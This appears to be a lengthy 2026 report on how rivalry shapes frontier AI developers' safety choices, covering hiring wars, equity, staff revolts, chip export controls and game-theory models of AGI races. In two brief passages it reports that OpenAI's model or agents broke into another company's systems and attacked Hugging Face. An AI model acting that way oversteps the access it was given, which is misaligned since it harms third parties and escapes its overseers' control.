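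OpenAI tightened these rules while it was competing hard with Anthropic, so rivalry doesn't always lead a company to weaken its commitments. But OpenAI tightened them after its own model had broken into another company's systems. Evidence that the danger is real can lead a company to strengthen its commitments, as can attention from regulators and the public after an accident.

Some commitments now overlap with legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It still keeps some practices in the Preparedness Framework because they go beyond what those laws require.

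### Asking for rules that bind rivals too

By the end of 2026 both companies were asking for common rules. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Anthropic took what he called first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

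OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers be required to show they have sufficient safeguards each time their models pass a new capability threshold. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they complained that they were making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. They gave their September pause as an example and said it put them at a real competitive disadvantage. Common standards would give each developer some of the assurance it needs, as in a stag hunt, that the others will cooperate if it does.

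The standards would need a measure that rivals could trust. OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. It also did not say who would enforce the thresholds.

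## How does competition for staff affect developers' choices?

Even if common standards bound companies, the researchers who build frontier models could still change employers, and a rival is usually ready to hire them. A developer that slows down risks losing people who want to work on the best models or whose wealth depends on its growth, but if it speeds up, it risks losing people who think it is being reckless.

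### Meta's campaign and how rivals responded

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI group. Meta also began offering researchers nine-figure deals, according to Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer*.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known figure from the campaign when he said on a podcast that month that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, and that the money wasn't simply a signing bonus. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that packages for the most elite researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

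To keep staff, OpenAI gave special bonuses, some worth millions, to about 1,000 researchers and engineers in August 2025, according to The Verge. It also changed its vesting rules. New employees used to wait a year before they owned any of the shares they had been promised. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and dropped it in December, according to The Wall Street Journal.

Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers to several of its employees, which were reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars. CEO Dario Amodei told staff that matching such offers would be unfair to everyone else, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*. A company might also hesitate because of the total cost. If a rival approached 20 of a hypothetical company's 1,000 researchers and keeping each one cost $5 million, matching the offers would cost $100 million.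 If the other 980 then demanded the same, the total would rise to $5 billion.

Some developers have hired whole teams without buying the companies they worked for. In July 2025, after OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of the coding start-up Windsurf fell through, Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. When that failed, it hired Sutskever's co-founder Daniel Gross, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*

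Young companies have trouble keeping the staff who attracted their investors. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her. Investors gave the company $2 billion before it had a product, or about $48 million for each of its 42 founding staff. About a year later, 13 of the 42 had left, and Meta had hired seven people from the company, according to Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*.

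Few figures compare retention across developers, and those that exist come from outsiders. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, against 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It based these estimates on its own tracking of people's careers rather than company records, and published them before Meta's campaign began.

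A newer figure is less useful. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of departing DeepMind researchers join Anthropic, but its summary doesn't name the source of the data. The share also doesn't show how many researchers moved.

### What researchers take with them

A researcher who changes jobs can't legally take code or confidential documents, but still remembers what worked and what didn't. Suppose developer A needed eight months to get a new training method working and spent five of them on versions that failed. Someone who knows which versions failed could help developer B do the same work in three months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, A's shorter lead would make it less careful.

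Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, is the clearest case of people using their know-how to build a competitor. It had its first Claude model by 2022, about a year after it started. But know-how isn't enough by itself. Thinking Machines had released only one product by early 2026, a tool for adapting existing models. Meta was still one of Anthropic's largest customers more than a year after its hiring campaign began.

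A company that is already ahead can also extend its lead by hiring from its rivals. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Google lost two senior researchers within a week in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Google had brought Shazeer back less than two years earlier, in August 2024, through a deal with his start-up Character.AI reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

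Contracts can slow the movement of staff between developers, but not everywhere. California, where most American frontier developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Britain sometimes does, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used such agreements to stop some of its British staff from joining rivals for up to a year. The top model on Epoch AI's index has typically stayed on top for about seven weeks, so much of what a researcher knows about current work could be out of date after a year away.

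The same movement of staff may make a slowdown easier to monitor, because a secret project is harder to hide if the people working on it have friends at rival companies or may soon work there. Easier monitoring would reduce the gain from cheating in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But news that spreads this way is unreliable and can set off a race by itself. A rumour about Anthropic's chatbot seems to have been enough to make OpenAI rush the release of ChatGPT.

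### Why a slower developer might lose people

Besides money, researchers want computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. A developer that falls behind can offer less computing power, because it has fewer customers to pay for it, and less influence, because fewer people use what its researchers make.

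Some researchers also expect AI to automate part of their work and weaken their bargaining position within a few years, so they want to become financially secure before then. A year in which their employer's shares don't grow could cost them a large part of their expected lifetime earnings.

The departures so far mostly fit this explanation but don't prove it. Newcomer reports that Google lost people and did badly in coding, but either may have caused the other. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left in 2026 and reportedly went back to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. She would have far more computing power there, but she said she left because being a co-founder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused role. Shazeer's departure fits poorly, because as co-leader of Gemini he presumably had all the computing power he could reasonably expect.

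How much a pause hurts researchers also depends on what the developer stops. If it stops training its largest model, it can give the idle chips to people doing smaller experiments or safety work. If it stops most research, ambitious people have much more reason to leave.

### How shares tie staff to growth

An employee who received $100,000 of Anthropic shares in 2023 held shares worth about $23 million by August 2026, according to Exame. That is a paper value that ignores dilution and limits on selling. If a long delay to a model cut the company's value by 10%, this employee would lose $2.3 million on paper, far more than most people could lose from a missed bonus.

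*Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The question may put off some people who come only for the money. But the answer is weak evidence of what a candidate would do, because candidates know what the interviewer hopes to hear and some spend thousands of dollars on coaching.

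Employees also have some formal power at Anthropic. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares for employees other than the founders, which carry no financial rights and vote only on limited matters. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On that reading, if the trust's directors delayed a valuable model, employees might help decide whether the trust prevailed, and many of them would have a lot of money at stake.

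Employees have the strongest financial reason to stay before their shares vest. Several of the departures from Thinking Machines came as early employees passed the one-year mark, after which they could leave without losing all their shares. Shares also give staff a reason to want the company to grow, but employees whose vested shares have made them rich may find it easier to object to that growth or resign on principle.

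Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, refused to sign when he left in spring 2024, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the terms that May, Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the threat and released former staff from the promise.

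### The revolt that brought Altman back

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, then chief scientist and a board member, supported the dismissal. By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman a job and was ready to hire any OpenAI employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four remaining directors left the board.

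OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't make employees stay. A job offer from Microsoft, a rival employer, made their threat to leave believable. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so employees could have resumed their work there fairly quickly, leaving the board in charge of a company with almost no staff.

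Employees had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a mass departure would probably have stopped the sale. Many were also loyal to Altman, the board had explained very little, and it is hard to refuse when nine in ten colleagues sign.

According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board removed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the staff revolt was a defeat for safety, as it is often described. We don't know whether staff would have revolted against a well-explained decision to delay a model, but any later board considering such a decision would have to allow for the possibility that they would.

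### Resigning over safety

Other employees have tried to change their company's course by leaving it. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* lists several of the best-known cases:

| Date | Who left | Employer | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Jan Leike, one of several safety researchers | OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research | Anthropic | The world was in "peril" |
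| July 2026 | Alex Turner, an alignment researcher | Google DeepMind | A Pentagon deal had no binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher | Anthropic | Developers were racing to build superintelligence |

Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week of February. These departures are evidence that some staff would give up a well-paid job over safety, but we can't tell from them how common such people are, because those who leave for more money rarely write public letters about it.

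Turner first tried persuasion, reportedly winning more than 250 employees' support for a petition and sending DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon deal. Google signed the deal anyway. It says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner says these commitments aren't binding. A petition from 250 employees is a much weaker threat than nearly the whole staff preparing to join Microsoft.

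Coxon gave up more than most when he left Anthropic. *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as promotion for Anthropic. However, he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could gain if Anthropic lost customers or staff. *AI #195* (Zvi) reports that he later pledged to donate his equity.

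Coxon's complaint was also narrower than some headlines suggested. He told Mills he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought people at Anthropic sometimes feared rivals too much, and that this fear helped to justify pushing ahead. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying that Anthropic understood the stakes but believed no one else would act responsibly.

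Coxon's resignation was unusual because important people who stayed publicly agreed with it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Public attention to AI risk then rose sharply (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*), and several chief executives called for a slowdown within days. Coxon may have made it easier for them to speak, but it is hard to say how much he changed, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier and executives had their own reasons to want common rules.

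### Pressure from those who stay

Employees can also push for restraint without leaving. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticised. Researchers and other staff say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California.

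An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, that the company's positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is improving. People close to the companies gave a third, that executives now expect some regulation and want to shape it. All three explanations may be partly right. The donation is the best evidence of staff influence, because researchers had criticised that particular group, but any of the three could explain the new views on regulation.

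Employees have also acted together across companies, and more than 1,000 backed a petition for "pacing the frontier". Anthropic researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi presents the firings as a sign that OpenAI will tolerate only limited dissent, though companies also have ordinary reasons to dismiss people who leak.

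When an employee resigns over safety concerns, the developer loses someone who could have applied this pressure from inside. If the most worried employees keep leaving, those who remain will on average be less worried, and the next decision to go faster will meet less resistance. Resigning helps more when it leads to outside action that the employee couldn't have brought about by staying.

Developers recruit some of their outside critics too. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim points to economists and philosophers who left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026, and to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a typical professor's salary. These hires may improve a company's decisions, but they leave fewer independent experts to judge it, and the new employees have the same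 financial interest in its growth as their colleagues.

### Who would leave during a pause?

An employee will stay if

pay + expected equity + value placed on the mission ≥ best outside offer,

where the outside offer includes the same three things at the other company. A pause changes several of these terms at once. It usually lowers expected equity, but it raises the value of the mission for someone who thinks the company has been going too fast.

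The table gives invented figures for three researchers, in millions of dollars over four years. Each line adds pay, expected equity and mission, in that order.

| Researcher | Without a pause | With a pause | Best outside offer | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who doesn't value the mission | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 | 2 + 4 + 0 = 6 | 7 | She leaves |
| Ben, who worries about safety | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 9.5 | He stays instead of leaving |
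| Chloe, who values the mission either way | 2 + 6 + 3 = 11 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 8 | None |

Suppose that in a company of 100, 20 researchers are like Ana and would leave if it paused, while 10 are like Ben and would leave if it didn't. Pausing would then lose the company 10 more researchers than continuing. If the numbers were reversed, it would keep more staff by pausing. In the first case, the company could also pause and keep all 20 researchers like Ana by paying each of them another $1 million, or $20 million in total. Headcounts can mislead, however, because losing two people who know how to run the largest training jobs may hurt more than losing 20 others.

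An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If so, many top researchers would leave a developer that neglected safety. But the investor offered no figures and has a financial interest in OpenAI's reputation. None of the reports on these departures measures whether a pause would drive away more staff than it kept or attracted. Measuring this would require records of who left and who joined before and after a pause, compared with those of a similar developer that carried on. Even then, a pause after a serious accident could affect staff differently from one that a company chose in advance.

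Each company should lose fewer people like Ana in a joint pause than if it paused alone. Suppose $4 million of her $7 million outside offer is expected equity. If the rival pauses too and its equity also loses a third of its value, the offer falls to about $5.7 million, which is less than the $6 million she gets by staying.

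## How does rivalry between the United States and China enter company decisions?

The rivalry affects AI companies partly through their governments, which they can't easily leave. The US government decides who may buy advanced chips, buys AI for its armed forces, and can badly damage a company by calling it a security risk. The Chinese government sets rules for Chinese developers. Companies also cite competition with China when they lobby politicians.

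### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the policy has changed direction several times. In September 2025, the US government extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, and both sides then shelved these measures under a trade truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs American export controls, suspended the subsidiary rule for a year.

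In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which opened a market to Nvidia. Until then it had refused licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 by default. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets several conditions. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The exports must not delay any American customer's order, so American developers keep first claim on the supply. An exporter can ship at most half as many units of a product to China as it ships to American customers, so if Nvidia sold a million H200s at home, it could sell at most 500,000 to China.

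China has ordered few H200s. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

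A rule issued on 16 November 2026 targets this rented capacity. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), while frontier developers train their models on tens of thousands.

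The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. By the think tank's projection, China would lose about a quarter of its computing power if it lost all its rented capacity. The actual loss should be smaller, because the bureau can still grant licences and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

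It is hard to say how much the controls slow Chinese developers. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy. If he is right, Chinese developers have got around the controls on the most advanced chips. But *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls slowed Chinese progress within weeks. The column defends the old policy on rented chips because it drew Chinese customers away from Chinese chipmakers and may have let American officials see what those customers were doing.

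### What each company asked Washington for

In March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each responded to a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan, and all three cited competition with China to support their proposals. That January, Nvidia had publicly attacked the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had written to limit chip sales to most countries. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

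| Company | Main requests | How they fit its business |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal rules in place of differing state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted material, and more data centres and power | It sells in every state, trains on vast amounts of text and needs more computing power than it has |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls, government testing of models for security risks and 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | It sells closed models and buys its chips in the United States, so controls hurt its rivals more than they hurt it |
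| Meta | No restrictions on open-weight models, and freedom to train on copyrighted material | It had given away its Llama models and wanted developers everywhere to build on them |
| Nvidia | Fewer limits on selling chips abroad, including to China | It makes the chips |

Anthropic and Nvidia share the goal of American leadership but disagree about selling chips to China. Anthropic argues that computing power is China's main shortage, so selling it chips would help it catch up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the United States benefits when Nvidia sells more in China. The usual argument for this is that Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, which will help Chinese chipmakers improve. Both effects may be real, with sales helping China sooner than restrictions would help its chipmakers. If so, someone who expects AGI within a few years should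 favour controls, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to favour sales.

Each company's request suits its own business, which is a reason to give its argument about China less weight but doesn't refute it. A request that would cost the company money is better evidence of what its leaders believe. Anthropic's call for government testing partly meets that standard, because the tests would apply to its own models. Nvidia has made no comparable request.

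Nvidia's dependence on Washington became visible in November 2026. Huang resigned after reports of an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. The woman had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, Bessent complained that the Commerce Department hadn't blacklisted the company, although four government agencies had wanted to.

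A little over a week later, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, hours after President Trump called for it. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, and he asked Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Administration officials had spent the weekend planning his return and gave the company assurances, according to *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News, 2026).

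### Defence contracts and permitted uses

In June 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced contracts of the same size for Anthropic, Google and xAI. The money matters little to companies this large, since the full $200 million would be about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the contracts also give a developer standing with the government and access to much larger defence budgets.

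Anthropic lost that standing because it refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The "supply chain risk" label that followed could do more damage than losing the contract, because it can prevent other defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their military work.

Anthropic's rivals were ready to take its place. On 27 February 2026, at the height of the dispute, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Google later signed the deal that led Alex Turner to resign from DeepMind.

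A government with several suppliers can replace one that refuses its terms. The developer then loses business, and the armed forces may not change what they do with AI. Developers would have more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same limits, but each could win the contract by accepting slightly looser ones. Anthropic's refusal may still have had some effect, since Altman felt the need to say that OpenAI's agreement covered the same two subjects.

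### How Chinese developers compete with fewer chips

A developer that is short of chips has trouble training new models while also serving millions of customers. Releasing a model's weights helps, because customers can run the model on their own computers or rent capacity from someone else. Releasing the weights also wins users in countries that don't want to depend on an American company. But the developer gives up some revenue and loses control over how people use the model.

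Chinese developers have also competed on price. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output. OpenAI charged $60, about 27 times as much, for the same amount from its comparable model, o1. Low prices and freely available model weights make it harder for American developers to earn back what they spend on training, so Chinese competition affects them even when their own models are better.

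Since August 2023, China has also required companies that offer generative AI to its public to follow content rules, including upholding "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules mainly protect the state's control of information, so they aren't evidence that Chinese developers do more to prevent catastrophic accidents.

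The US government could cut Chinese developers off from part of their foreign market. According to Singh, a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers feared the US would ban or restrict Chinese open-weight models. A ban would protect American developers from cheap competition, whether or not it improved security.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap measure different things. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures performance on cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, while Epoch AI measures general capability.

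| What trails what | Gap | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models behind best closed ones, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute |

The four-month figure shows how soon anyone can download a model close to the frontier. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the figure is not an estimate of China's position. The seven-month figure is an average over several years, so the gap in late 2026 could be wider or narrower. Bessent's "many years" refers to making chips. A country can be years behind in chipmaking but only months behind in models if it can buy, rent or smuggle the chips it needs.

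These estimates also cover only models that outsiders can test. If American developers wait three months to release a new model and Chinese developers wait one, a seven-month gap between public models means a nine-month gap between the models developers have internally.

A seven-month lead over China belongs to the United States as a whole, not to any one company. The top American developers are usually only weeks apart, so a company that stopped alone for three months would probably fall behind its American rivals long before a Chinese one caught up. If all the American developers stopped for three months, they would still be about four months ahead. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against a short joint slowdown, but a stronger one against a long slowdown or against relying on a lead that stolen or leaked research could shorten.

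### When two countries sabotage each other

Some researchers treat the two governments, rather than the companies, as the players in the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give both countries the fastest economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

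Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries each get a payoff of 4 if neither sabotages the other. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 2. Each country therefore does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. US export controls resemble this sabotage because the United States gives up sales to slow China down. China does the same to the United States with its controls on rare earths.

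Root then adds the possibility that AGI will produce decisive "wonder weapons", that the countries play repeatedly, and that one of them may strike first. Each addition makes the competition worse. This is surprising for repeated play, which often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. But a decisive weapon could leave the victim unable to punish.

Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes the risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, which build up over time. In the example, suppose that sabotage by either country raises these risks enough to lower both countries' payoffs by 2. A country that sabotages alone then gets 3, less than the 4 it would get if both cooperated. But if the other country is already sabotaging, it still does better by joining in, which gives it 0, than by holding back, which gives it −1. This turns the prisoner's dilemma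 into a stag hunt, in which each country needs assurance that the other will cooperate.

### Why a shared disaster may not deter either side

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In the paper's model, two players each decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize. If the AGI goes wrong, both suffer the same loss. As in the earlier example of two racing firms, that loss doesn't affect a player's decision if it expects its rival to deploy anyway.

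A simplified version, which leaves out the way the prize changes over time in Tan's model, shows the effect. Suppose AGI is worth *V* to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying costs 20 and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The first country expects 0.8*V* − 20 − 0.2*D*, and the country that waits expects −0.2*D*. Deploying first is better whenever

0.8*V* − 20 − 0.2*D* > −0.2*D*, which simplifies to *V* > 25.

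*D* has disappeared. But it still determines whether deployment is worthwhile compared with neither country deploying.

| Loss to each country from a disaster | A country deploys first rather than wait if *V* is above | Deploying is worthwhile for that country if *V* is above | Deploying is worthwhile for both countries together if *V* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 500 | 25 | 150 | 275 |

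If *D* is 100 and *V* is between 25 and 50, each country rushes to deploy something it expects will leave it worse off. Tan calls this range of *V* the suicide region. When *D* rises to 500, the region grows to between 25 and 150. The countries still race when the disaster would be worse, and their racing is irrational for the world in more cases, even though each country is choosing its best reply to the other.

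Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a penalty on whoever causes the disaster, set at twice *D* to cover both players' losses. With *D* at 100, a penalty of 200 would raise the point at which a country deploys from 25 to 75. The second is to share the prize. To have the same effect in the simplified version, the winner would have to give the loser a third of the prize when *D* is 100 and about 45% when *D* is 500. A government can fine a company in its territory, but no court could collect such a penalty from the United States or China. Sharing the prize is therefore more plausible between states, although a country that had just gained a decisive advantage could refuse to share.

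Tan also argues that "warning shots", meaning disasters that fall short of destroying humanity, won't slow the race because the winner still gets the prize. This may be too strong, because a warning shot could change people's estimate of how likely AGI is to fail. If the chance of disaster rose from 20% to 60%, the winner would be less likely to enjoy the prize, and a country in the example would deploy only if *V* was above 50, rather than 25.

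The main disagreement is about what each country expects the other to do. In the RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference between the two models to timing. The players in the RAND model choose before the race starts, whereas Tan's already take the rival's acceleration for granted. If one country's waiting would lead the other to wait, the disaster term *D* no longer cancels out, and a larger *D* makes restraint more attractive. Governments that say the other side will never slow down can therefore help create the situation Tan describes.

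### The case for racing and the case against it

The best-known case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He worried about falling even months behind because he expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage. He thought China could catch up by stealing research from poorly guarded American laboratories and by building power stations faster. He therefore wanted the United States and its allies to secure the laboratories, build the data centres on their own territory and involve the government in developing superintelligence.

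He argues partly from safety, as the developers do when they make their own case for staying ahead. A country with a two-year lead could spend some of that time making its systems safe, while a country with a two-month lead would have almost no time to be careful. Once ahead, the United States could also offer China a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that the winner of a race to AGI probably could not dominate the loser completely, and that racing leaves too little time for safety research to work. Racing could also cause a nuclear crisis, because a country that expects a rival's AI to make its own weapons useless has a reason to strike before that happens. The paper argues that cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of AGI at much lower risk.

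In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) questions whether the first country to adopt advanced AI would stay ahead, and argues that countries should aim for the largest benefit over time after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. Suppose country A adopts advanced AI a year before country B. A gains 10 a year but loses 4 to accidents, while B also gains 10 but manages the risks better and loses only 2. A is 6 ahead when B starts, and B catches up after three years. This argument assumes that B remains independent through the early period, which Aschenbrenner doubts.

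Aschenbrenner's case also depends on the leading country being willing to give up some of its lead to work on safety. Bessent has said that American developers need to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that wants to preserve its lead won't want its companies to slow down for safety. The race would then have increased the risk without providing the extra time that was meant to justify it.

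### Trump's position and the talks with China

Within a day of Amodei's proposal, Trump rejected the AI slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk had endorsed. On 13 September 2026 he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead in AI and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but named no rules, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces". Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that some of his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as self-serving and that Congress was divided.

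A developer that wanted rules for the whole industry couldn't expect much help from the White House. Trump preferred voluntary commitments, such as the accord that six companies signed at the end of September. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). He prefers to call AI of any kind "super intelligence."

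In an AP-NORC poll from late September, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, although Trump can veto their bills.

Trump was more willing to talk to China than to restrain American companies. Before President Xi Jinping's visit in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments still agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence"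 where the Chinese one uses "AI".

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods could make both countries safer without requiring either to slow down, so they are easier to agree on than limits.

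Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that AI shouldn't launch major military operations without human involvement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance or what counts as a major operation, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding overlaps with one of the limits Anthropic had insisted on but is weaker, because fully autonomous weapons could still operate in smaller operations.

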